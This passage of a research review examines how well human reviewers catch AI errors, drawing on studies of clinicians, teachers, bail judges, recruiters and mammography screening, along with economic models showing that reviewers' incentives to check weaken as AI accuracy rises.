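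*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI advice made a correct decision much more likely, but incorrect advice lowered accuracy below what people achieved without AI. Other research in the same review found that non-specialists and junior trainees agreed with wrong outputs more often.

Training people about AI may not be enough to prevent this. Sánchez includes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a language model's wrong advice. Sánchez considers the evidence of benefit stronger than the evidence that reliance on AI can impair performance, because the latter comes from single studies or limited designs. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also mentions signs of overreliance. In this randomised study, an AI made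 suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient.

Results from real clinics can look better. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which some physicians received help from a chatbot and others did not. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the two groups' clinical notes apart, and there were no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence that physicians would catch errors, because a physician who copies a correct assessment may produce the same note they would have written anyway.

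### Reviewers who have the answer in front of them

A reviewer may miss an error because it is hard to see. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026, PNAS Nexus) reports an experiment that removed most of that difficulty. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already labelled correct or incorrect, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The proposed mark was always wrong, because some teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved 8 points, and the others saw one, which deserved 2. The researchers told teachers, at random, that the proposed mark came from either a colleague or an AI grader, and then asked them for their own mark.

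Although the task only required counting, teachers on average corrected only part of the error in the proposed marks, which were 3 points away from the fair mark. When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if it was labelled as the AI's, ending up 1.6 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.4 if it was labelled as a colleague's. When it was too lenient, they ended up 1.8 points away with the AI label and 1.9 with the colleague label, a difference that was not statistically significant.

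Goulas and colleagues put the effect of the AI label on harsh marks at 22% after adjusting for teachers' characteristics, which raises the difference from 0.2 to 0.3 points. Without the adjustments, the effect is about 14%. By either figure, most of the uncorrected error was also present with a human label, so people stay close to a colleague's number as well as a machine's.

The researchers attribute most of the label's effect to teachers' belief in the AI's competence. This explanation is less secure than the main result, because teachers rated the grader's competence only after giving their own mark, and they rated human graders as more able than the AI in both the harsh and the lenient case. They were also mildly unwilling to let AI grade at all, averaging about −1 on a scale from −5 to +5. The harsh marks suggest that such opinions do not make teachers sceptical reviewers. The effect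 seemed stronger among younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers, though the differences between groups are uncertain.

In the model *d × w × a* from the first section, this experiment brings *d*, the chance of noticing the error, about as close to 1 as a design can. The chance that a workable alternative exists, *a*, was also close to 1 because the teacher's own mark was final. Some teachers may have skipped the checklist, but for the rest the shortfall comes from *w*, the willingness to act on what they could see.

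### Why wrong outputs survive review

Anchoring is one mechanism behind these results. People start from the answer they are shown, adjust it too little and look for evidence that fits it. This is why researchers had high hopes for having reviewers judge a case before seeing the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reported that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. But *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper on errors that clinicians and language models share, cites a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing did not reduce diagnostic error among medical students, and Schlicker's participants gained nothing from it either. Reviewers who judge first have their own opinion, but they still have to decide what to do when it conflicts with the AI's.

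Deferring to the AI can be sensible at that point. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right in 86% of cases. If the AI's accuracy has dropped to 60%, it is right in only 27% of their disagreements. A physician who still believes the AI is 96% accurate will defer to it even then, and has little chance of correcting that outdated belief without learning the true diagnosis.

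Under the same assumptions, a decline in the AI's accuracy is hard to notice. This physician would disagree with a perfect AI in 20% of cases, purely through the physician's own mistakes. If the AI's accuracy falls to 90%, they disagree in 26%. Over ten cases, disagreements rise from two to two or three, and the physician has no sign that the extra one is the AI's fault. Sánchez cites a deployed model for predicting sepsis that performed poorly when outside researchers tested it, a problem that routine use had not exposed. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model assigned the higher risk to the right patient only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

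Errors were also far more common in the experiments than in most systems that organisations would buy. Reviewers who see one wrong output in a hundred get little practice in spotting errors and, as the next section explains, have good reasons to check less. Laboratory figures may therefore overstate how well reviewers do in daily work, although participants have less at stake than a doctor or a caseworker.

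A wrong diagnosis from a language model may come with an orderly rationale in professional vocabulary, which can make it look as though somebody has already checked it. How much this matters is not yet clear. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* points out that research has mostly scored whether the model's diagnosis was correct and neglected how its explanation influences the physician. The evidence about effort is firmer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify independently. For example, a physician checking a rationale that refers to six test results has to look up all six.

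The same review finds that visual or written explanations of an AI's output do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in incorrect recommendations. The antidepressant experiment that the EDPS describes had a similar result. An explanation helps if it exposes the flaw, for example by showing that the AI relied on the wrong patient's blood test. An explanation that only makes a wrong conclusion sound reasonable leaves the reviewer worse off than no explanation would.

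### Many overrides, little correction

Reviewers can also reject too much, as in the European Commission's Joint Research Centre study of hiring and lending professionals, whose main findings are in the previous section. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) gives the full design, which shows what the professionals were rejecting.

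The researchers had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. They then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" ones also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Next, 1,411 professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with grades from one of these models. The researchers paid them according to how well a chosen applicant had performed, and told everyone who saw a generic model's grades that relying on them might lead to discrimination.

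The professionals followed neither kind of AI closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They earned no more than colleagues who worked alone, and most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

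The discriminatory AI still influenced them, even though they had a warning about the bias, could see how much each characteristic contributed to the grade, and often overrode the AI. Professionals who worked alone somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

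This result should make regulators careful about treating override rates as evidence of effective supervision. An auditor who saw only how often these professionals overrode the AI would have concluded that they were supervising it actively. In follow-up interviews, participants said they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The experiment gave them neither, and they said that without feedback they could not judge the results of their decisions.

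### What happened when judges overrode an algorithm

Bail decisions allow a stricter test, because researchers can observe what happened to the people judges released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) studies a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where an algorithm predicts whether defendants will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention. Judges see the recommendation and may override it.

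Some judges simply release more people than others, which would distort a direct comparison. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For judge *j*, they calculate

**ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm)**

where *M(judge)* is the share of released defendants who went on to commit misconduct, and *M(algorithm)* is the share that would have done so if the algorithm had released the same number of people, starting with those at lowest risk. A positive result means that the judge's discretion made decisions less accurate.

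Nobody knows how detained defendants would have behaved if released, so the researchers estimate this from the outcomes under different judges. The city assigns cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges receive similar defendants. The results depend on this extrapolation, though they held up under several versions of it.

On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm and generally reduced the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same risk of misconduct, while the less accurate judges widened it. This weakens the defence that judges give up some accuracy to be fairer.

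The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and had similar experience, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have used relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to have been less swayed by irrelevant events. After hearing that an unrelated defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release, the less accurate judges became more likely to detain low-risk people, while the better judges largely ignored the news.

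Angelova and colleagues cite similar findings from other fields. Hiring managers who often overrode an algorithm ended up with worse hires, and most departures from treatment guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But in another study they cite, child-protection hotline workers were more likely to override a risk score when the system had calculated it incorrectly. This is some of the best field evidence that reviewers can catch a malfunction. Like the best judges, the hotline workers may have had information the algorithm lacked, because they had spoken to the callers.

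A bail judge's legal task is to predict misconduct, so one measure captures most of what matters. A benefits caseworker or a physician may be right to override an AI for reasons that don't appear in any outcome data. The 90% figure comes from a prediction task in one city and is weak evidence of how often caseworkers or physicians make things worse.

### When the AI alone does better

Physicians have also failed to benefit from good advice from language models. In a randomised trial with 50 physicians that Sánchez reviews, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference well within chance. The model alone scored 92%. This may be because physicians often dismiss accurate suggestions that contradict their first impression and accept inaccurate ones that match it, a pattern described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of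 Medical AI*. Much stronger models have appeared since, and later studies have been more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a second trial with GPT-4 found a modest improvement, and that other work suggests larger benefits when physicians receive training or when the AI has a defined place in the workflow.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled experiments of this kind and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. This is a demanding standard, because a team can do better than the unaided person and still not meet it. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible definitions of successful supervision. The first requires the person and the AI together to do better than the AI alone,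 and the second requires them to do no worse than the person alone. Their participants did not meet the first requirement when the AI was good, and did not meet the second when it was bad.

### Mammography with AI support

Breast cancer screening in Sweden provides the best evidence that professionals and AI can do better together. In the MASAI trial, researchers at Lund University randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. In the standard group, two radiologists read each examination. In the AI group, a system gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low- and intermediate-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

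AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading mammograms by 44%. The extra cancers might never have caused harm, so finding more of them is not enough to show that screening improved. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. Their final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (The Lancet, January 2026), reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

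Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described the result, 82 interval cancers with AI support against 93 without, as fewer missed cancers. This slightly overstates the finding, because the difference was not statistically significant and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers set out to show that AI support was not more than 20% worse, and narrowly succeeded. Other measures were clearer, with AI-supported screening detecting 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without AI, and false alarms equally rare in both groups. The effect on deaths from breast cancer remains unknown.

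*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* lists studies without random assignment that also found higher detection, by 17% and 18%. Detection also rose in a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients reported by Sánchez, where doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 55% of patients when an AI highlighted possible growths, compared with 40% without it.

These results show that professionals can sometimes work well with AI. Sánchez finds the benefit concentrated in well-defined detection tasks, plausibly because a mark on an image is easy to check. A radiologist can look at the spot, and a doctor performing a colonoscopy can move the camera closer, but a diagnosis based on a long patient history can't be checked by looking in one place.

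MASAI compared two complete workflows. It did not measure how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught, and nobody deliberately made the AI fail. The results support using this system while it works as well as it did in the trial. They do not show what radiologists would do if the system began giving cancers low scores and many of those examinations therefore went to one reader instead of two.

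### Deference can be right and still remove a check

If reviewers change an AI's output for the worse more often than for the better, deferring to it improves the results. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they spoil. Review raises accuracy only if

**e × c > (1 − e) × f**

Reviewers make a system that is wrong 10% of the time more accurate only if they are more than 9 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a correct one. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, they must be more than 99 times as likely. Reviewers who corrected 58% of wrong outputs, the rate in Schlicker's last block, would improve a system with a 1% error rate only if they spoiled fewer than 6 in every 1,000 correct outputs. A lower ratio is enough where a missed error does more harm than a needless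 change, as when missing a bleed is worse than taking a second look at the scan.

Some AI systems already work without a reviewer for each case. Sánchez describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which an AI screened for eye disease with no specialist checking the images at the point of care. It detected 87% of those who had the disease and correctly cleared 91% of those who did not, which met the targets set for the FDA. Adding a tired or hesitant reviewer to such a task could make screening worse.

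Deferring to the AI can give better average accuracy than checking independently, but it is not a safeguard, because a reviewer who accepts everything stops none of the AI's errors. In a hypothetical example, an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer who checks independently corrects 40 of those but introduces errors into 5% of the 950 correct outputs, or about 48. That leaves 58 errors, eight more than if the reviewer had accepted everything. If a faulty update then raises the AI's errors to 300, the independent reviewer, at the same rates, corrects 240 and introduces 35, leaving 95, while the deferring reviewer leaves all 300.

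The organisation in this example accepts eight extra errors in normal times in exchange for protection against the bad update. Whether that is worth it depends on how likely such a failure is and how much harm it would do. The calculation assumes the reviewer stays as alert and independent after months of good results as at the start, which Schlicker's experiment gives reason to doubt.

A reviewer's independence from the AI matters as much as their alertness. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* argues that a second reader adds safety only if the two readers do not fail on the same cases for the same reasons. If the AI and the radiologist both overlook faint tumours in dense tissue, even a careful radiologist will miss the ones the AI missed. The paper argues that this overlap determines whether a clinician and a model do better together, and proposes that health systems measure it. A reviewer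 who defers to the AI has the greatest possible overlap, because they repeat all of its errors.

In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish screening study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. If its score exceeded a set threshold, the examination went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading. The AI's result could not influence the radiologists' first judgement, and they could still find a cancer that it had scored as harmless. But because two radiologists read every image, the design does not achieve the reduction in work that MASAI did.

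A deployer can also use independent judgements to discover that its AI has begun to fail. If radiologists who used to disagree with it on 3% of scans start to disagree on 8%, the deployer can investigate, even if no single radiologist has noticed a change. If the radiologists accept every output, the rate of disagreement stays at zero whether the AI is right 99% of the time or 60%.

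## Why careful checking pays less as AI becomes more accurate

An employer can tell from a reviewer's signature that a review took place, but not how much attention went into it. Economists call this a problem of unobserved effort, in which one party pays for another's work but sees only the results. For example, an insurer whose AI system prepares decisions on claims may find out later which decisions were wrong and reward the reviewers whose decisions were right. But if the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who approves every decision without reading it will also have a nearly perfect record.

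A reviewer may be competent, well informed and free of bias and still check less, because checking takes time and concentration and seldom changes anything. In the model *d × w × a*, this lowers *d*, the chance of noticing an error, because the reviewer has decided in advance how hard to look.

### A model of the reviewer's effort

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, describe this choice mathematically. The AI produces a wrong output with probability *p*. The reviewer chooses a level of effort *e* between 0, which means submitting whatever the AI produced, and 1, which means checking so thoroughly that no error gets through. Effort costs the reviewer *c(e)*, and each extra bit costs at least as much as the one before. If the AI has made an error, the reviewer catches it with probability *q(e)*, which rises with effort but with diminishing returns. An output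 ends up wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer misses the error, so accuracy is

**1 − p(1 − q(e))**

The reviewer knows *p* and the payment rule, and chooses the effort that best balances expected pay against cost. The model assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct output, which is more favorable to human review than the results of the experiments in the previous section.

A simple case shows the mechanism. Let *q(e) = e* and *c(e) = e²/2*, and suppose that the insurer pays a reward *R* for each correct output. The reviewer's expected payoff per output is

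**R(1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2**

A little more effort raises the expected reward at the rate *pR* and the cost at the rate *e*. The reviewer stops where the two are equal, which gives

**e = pR**

up to the maximum of 1. If the AI makes a tenth as many errors, the same reward buys a tenth of the effort. The table shows what it takes to keep effort at 0.5, so that the reviewer catches half of the AI's errors.

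| AI error rate *p* | Reward *R* per correct output | Errors caught per 1,000 outputs | Pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 50 | 95 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 5 | 9,950 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 0.5 | 999,500 |

A full check takes 0.5 units of the reviewer's time and effort, on an arbitrary scale. If that is worth $1, the last row means paying $1,000 for every correct output. Nearly all of that money would be paid for outputs the AI would have got right anyway.

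A more accurate AI usually still results in fewer errors getting past the reviewer. With the reward fixed at 5, the number falls from 50 per 1,000 outputs at *p* = 0.1 to 9.5 at *p* = 0.01 and about 1 at *p* = 0.001. In one range, however, greater accuracy makes the results worse. At *p* = 0.2, the same reward is enough to induce full effort and no errors get through, so reducing the error rate from 20% to 10% raises the number of missed errors from 0 to 50 per 1,000 outputs.

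The insurer loses protection against a failure. At *p* = 0.001 and a reward of 5, reviewers' effort is 0.005. If a faulty update then raises the error rate to 0.1 and nobody tells the reviewers, the AI makes 200 errors in every 2,000 outputs and they catch one. Reviewers who expected that error rate would have caught half of the errors.

### Why a cleverer bonus does not solve the problem

Yin and colleagues prove two general results. The first covers linear schemes, such as a fixed sum per correct output or per correct output in a random spot check, for reviewers who value every extra dollar equally. To sustain any given level of effort, expected pay must be at least

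**C × 1/p**

where *C* is a constant that depends on the level of effort. The second covers any scheme that depends only on which outputs turned out correct and pays more for better records. It may set a target for overall accuracy, pay out by lottery or reward agreement with other reviewers. Expected pay must then be at least

**μ⁻¹(C log(1/p))**

where *μ* describes how much the reviewer values money and *μ⁻¹* converts that value back into a sum. This also grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

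As AI becomes more accurate, the records of careful and careless reviewers become harder to tell apart. Suppose the AI is wrong once in 1,000 outputs and two reviewers each handle 1,000. The one who never looks has a 37% chance of a spotless record, and the one who catches half the errors has a 61% chance. An employer who pays for spotless records will often reward the careless reviewer and fail to reward the careful one. At an error rate of 10%, the same reviewers would let through about 100 and 50 errors, so the difference between them would be clear.

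The second result is weaker than "without limit" suggests. As *p* falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the minimum cost only triples for a reviewer who values every dollar equally, while under a linear scheme it rises a hundredfold. The real cost may be higher than this minimum, but the result does not show that a well-designed bonus is unaffordable at the error rates of today's systems. Yin and colleagues' experiments do not test the model's assumptions about behaviour, because they use reviewers who behave as it assumes.

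The theorems do not cover two kinds of payment. One is a penalty, because pay in the model cannot drop below zero. If the insurer could deduct 500 for each wrong output at *p* = 0.001, the reviewer would again choose an effort of 0.5, and base pay of less than 0.4 per output would make the job worth taking. But a single deduction would equal the compensation a reviewer needs for the effort of 4,000 reviews, and it would fall on people who had checked as carefully as the employer wanted. Legal liability, which the next section covers, also relies on penalties.

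The other is a bounty for each AI error that a reviewer corrects. The reviewer would earn it only about once in 2,000 outputs, so a bounty of 500 would cost the insurer an average of 0.25 per output. But such a rare payment would have little appeal for a reviewer who dislikes risk, and the insurer would have to verify every override. Yin and colleagues instead propose planted-error checks, which the employer can run as often as it chooses, however accurate the AI is.

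### The human-AI contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School identified this problem in a 2025 paper and called it the human-AI contracting paradox. In their model, an AI fails rarely and unpredictably, and a firm has to pay people to stay vigilant. As the AI's error rate falls, the pay needed rises in inverse proportion. Yin and colleagues treat this result as a special case of their first theorem.

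According to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's business journal, a firm may rationally limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because that keeps people engaged. This can be so even when a person and an AI together would give the firm the best results.

The simple model above shows roughly how much worthwhile checking is lost. Suppose the AI's error rate, *p*, is 1% and each wrong output costs the insurer 100. A full check is worth doing because it saves 1 on average and costs the reviewer 0.5. But an insurer that pays per correct output gains from offering a reward only if an error costs it more than *(1 − p)/p²*, or 9,900. For any loss between 100 and 9,900, full checking is worth more than it costs, but the insurer does not pay for any. At an error rate of 0.1%, the range is 1,000 to 999,000.

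This calculation assumes that the insurer pays reviewers only the reward. Most employers have to pay a wage anyway, and they can turn part of it into an accuracy bonus at no extra cost. That helps while the AI is moderately accurate, but a normal wage is too small to cover the sums in the last row of the table.

Bastani and Cachon's work also suggests that it matters whether people can tell where an AI is likely to fail. Suppose the AI is wrong in 1% of claims, but all its errors are in an identifiable tenth of the claims, such as those with foreign invoices. The error rate in that tenth is 10%, so a reward of 5 is enough where 50 was needed before, and the insurer can let the other claims through unchecked. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing when to let the AI take a task as a separate skill from reviewing or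 fixing its output. Targeted checking works only if the failures follow a pattern, and once a provider fixes the known weak spots, the remaining errors may be ones that nobody can predict.

Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, model investment projects in which people and AI do different tasks. A better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the firm has to pay the worker more to make diligence worthwhile. According to Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, the economist Susan Athey has argued that a firm might sensibly leave a decision to a person even if the AI would decide better, because people are more attentive when they have the authority to decide. On that view, a reviewer with no real say in the decision has even less reason to check the AI's work.

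### Experiments with better and worse AI

The best-known test is a field experiment in Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022). He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview for a job that needed strong mathematics. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so each candidate's real ability was known. Some recruiters had no AI, and others had one that was right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. Dell'Acqua told recruiters how accurate their AI was, let them practise with feedback, and paid them up to $20 for accuracy on top of their hourly rate.

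Recruiters using the 75%-accurate AI spent more time on each application and followed the AI's recommendations less often than those using the 85%-accurate AI. They also made slightly better decisions, but this result is fragile. The difference was not statistically significant on a plain count of right and wrong decisions, only on a ten-point scale that also reflected the recruiters' confidence.

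Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, instead uses the same numbers to argue for removing people from simple prediction tasks like this one. By Collins's reading, recruiters were right about 72% of the time without AI, 75% with the weaker AI and 74% with the better one. The better AI would have scored 85% alone, so the recruiters made its results much worse. Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The instructions described the two systems in different words (such as "very well" and "well") as well as different numbers, so it is unclear which the recruiters reacted to. Collins is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

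These recruiters looked less carefully and still overrode the 85%-accurate AI too often, much as Schlicker's participants intervened too much while their AI was good. Saving effort alone does not explain this, since anyone who only wanted the bonus should have followed the AI every time.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked about 1,500 people to judge whether statements were true or false. Participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, could search the web, and earned a 35-cent bonus for each correct answer. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it certain to be true than when it put the chances at 50%.

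In a second stage, participants saw some statements without a useful AI estimate and spent about 48 seconds on each. When they were shown the estimate, they spent seven seconds less on statements the AI was confident were true, but only one second less on those it was unsure about. This is consistent with the effort model's prediction that people check less carefully where a check is least likely to change the answer.

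The drop in effort reduced accuracy only modestly, however. Seeing the AI's estimate still raised accuracy from about 69% to 73%. Participants' bigger mistake was to trust their own information too much and overrule the AI when it was confident and usually right. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that in this setting effort falls too little for a more informative AI to worsen results, contrary to Dell'Acqua's finding. They recommend automating the cases where the AI is confident and giving people the rest, but estimate that with a frontier model from mid-2026 this arrangement would do only negligibly better than the AI alone.

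Both experiments support the claim that people put in less effort when the AI seems more reliable. But the theorems matter most when the AI is far more accurate than it was in either experiment. Its answers were right about 73% of the time in one experiment and 75% or 85% of the time in the central comparison of the other. With an AI that is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, researchers would have to watch each reviewer handle thousands of outputs to see a handful of errors.

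### Does paying for accuracy make people check?

If reviewers skip checks because checking isn't worth the effort, paying them should help, and several recent experiments find that it does, to a limited extent. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning puzzles with an obvious but wrong answer, and a chatbot they had secretly programmed to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that people who consulted the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than those working alone when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

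In a third experiment with 450 participants, half earned a 20-cent bonus for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. The share of wrong advice that people rejected rose from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. That is a large increase for such a small bonus, but people still accepted more than half of the wrong advice. The same participants received both the bonus and the feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Feedback may account for much of the increase because it exposed the chatbot's errors within seconds, and few claims reviewers or radiologists get feedback that quickly.

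*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with access to AI advice almost stopped admitting that they did not know an answer. Paying them for accuracy made them less willing to rely on the AI and more often correct, but they still said "I don't know" less often than people without AI. This matters for supervision because a reviewer who admits to being unsure can pass the case to someone else.

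A badly aimed bonus can also backfire. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people five minutes to identify distorted images. For each image, participants could accept the AI's answer or work it out themselves. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had worked it out themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had worked it out themselves and the AI was not confident about the image.

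| | Standard reward | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

Both bonuses changed behaviour a lot but barely improved accuracy. With a bonus on every image, many people chose to "solve" an image and then submitted the AI's answer. Some of those matches must have been honest agreement, but several participants said they did it for the money. The targeted bonus was more effective on images that people tended to identify better than the AI did, raising accuracy on them from 50% to 57%. It also increased mental strain, and people finished fewer images.

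An employer who paid for overrides would have the same problem, because reviewers would override the AI to earn the money whether or not they had thought about the case. The targeted bonus also works only if the AI's confidence scores are reliable. It gives reviewers no reason to look for errors the AI makes with high confidence, which are the errors that most need a reviewer.

### When acceptable work becomes cheap

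So far the job has stayed the same, but Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) argue in *Toward a Bad Job Economy* that firms may redesign it. They assume that AI reduces the effort needed for acceptable work more than for careful work. A claims reviewer can now produce a presentable decision letter in seconds, but still has to read the file to make sure the letter is right.

In a hypothetical example of their model, a good result is worth 100 to a firm. Careful work always produces one, and acceptable work does so 80% of the time. Careful work costs the worker 10 in effort, and acceptable work costs 6. Since the firm cannot see effort, it pays only for good results. To get careful work, it has to offer 20 for a good result, because a worker who does acceptable work would still be paid 80% of the time. The firm then earns 80, compared with 74 if it asked only for acceptable work and paid 6 for it.

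AI now cuts the cost of careful work to 9 and of acceptable work to 2. The worker is more tempted to do only acceptable work, so the firm would have to offer 35 to get careful work, which would leave it with 65. Instead, it pays 2 for acceptable work and earns 78. The worker's gain over the cost of effort falls from 10 to 0, and the firm earns 2 less than before, even though AI has made both kinds of work easier. Fahn and colleagues show that this can happen even if nobody wants it, because workers who can adopt AI on their own will do so.

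They call the first arrangement a good job and the second a bad one. Good jobs involve judgement, verification and responsibility for quality, and the law expects much the same of a reviewer. If they are right, employers may stop asking for careful review at all, and a bonus for accuracy would then have no careful review to encourage.

The argument depends on its assumption about costs, which Fahn and colleagues base on studies of writing, customer support and similar work, where AI helped weaker performers most. Those studies did not cover people checking AI outputs. Some tools might do the opposite and make careful checking easier, for example by linking each statement in a decision letter to the page of the file that supports it. In the numerical example, if AI cut the cost of careful work to 5 and left the cost of acceptable work at 6, careful work would need no extra reward.

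### Professional ethics, long employment and serious harm

One objection is that radiologists and judges do not work for a bonus per correct answer. Knowledge at Wharton claims that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when an AI rarely fails, but gives no data. Based on the model, whether norms can do so seems to depend on what kind of conscience a professional has.

Suppose a doctor receives no bonus but minds a missed error as much as losing 50 units. Effort is then *e = 50p*, so the doctor checks fully at an error rate of 10%, half as hard at 1%, and hardly at all at 0.1%. Concern for patients, like a bonus, motivates less checking as the AI improves, because both depend on how likely checking is to make a difference. A doctor who feels that signing an unread scan is wrong in itself values the effort of checking for its own sake, and that value does not shrink as the AI improves.

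Yin and colleagues rule out this second doctor in their theorems by assuming that every increase in effort is a burden. Fahn and colleagues allow for some effort that workers make without extra reward, perhaps out of intrinsic motivation, but they treat it as the minimum and not as careful work. None of these studies answers the empirical question of how much checking a sense of duty can sustain, or for how long. One discouraging sign is that, in research cited by Holstein and colleagues, working with AI improved people's performance but undermined their intrinsic motivation.

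Long employment helps less than one might expect. The prospect of promotion or dismissal is a powerful incentive, but if it depends only on a record of correct outputs, it is another payment for accuracy, and the second theorem applies to it. A longer record does make it easier to tell careful reviewers from careless ones. If the AI makes errors in 0.1% of 100,000 outputs, a reviewer who never looks lets through about 100 errors, while one who catches half lets through about 50. But the employer would have to find out whether each of the 100,000 outputs was correct, and the difference would become harder to detect again with the next improvement in the AI.

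Long employment can let an employer observe effort directly. A head of department who works alongside a radiologist for years knows whether that person opens the earlier scans and asks awkward questions. The theorems do not apply to rewards based on that knowledge, so they describe remote, piecemeal work such as data labelling much better than work in a small hospital team.

The strongest reason to keep checking a very accurate AI is that its rare errors can do serious harm. If the AI makes an error in 1 of every 1,000 cases, a check that costs $1 and catches every error is worth making when an error does more than $1,000 of harm. That justifies checking for missed brain bleeds but not for wrongly categorised $40 invoices. Even when a check is worthwhile, the reviewer may not do it carefully, because the harm falls on the patient and the reviewer's effort depends on how much of that harm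 the reviewer feels or has to answer for.

### Choosing not to look

Economists use the term "rational inattention" for ignoring information because using it would take more time or effort than the expected benefit justifies. From the outside it looks the same as automation bias, since the reviewer approves a wrong output in both cases, but only automation bias involves a misjudgment by the reviewer.

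Holstein and colleagues show that even a perfectly informed person may defer to an AI that is less accurate than they are. In their model, a person accepts the AI's answer when

**P(AI) ≥ P(human) − λ/(γ + β)**

where *P* is the chance of being right, *λ* is the cost of working out the answer, *γ* is the reward for a correct answer and *β* the penalty for a wrong one. Take a person who would be right 90% of the time, an AI that is right 85% of the time, and an effort cost of 1. If the reward and the penalty add up to 10, the threshold is 80% and the person accepts the AI's answer. If they add up to 100, it is 89% and the person does the work.

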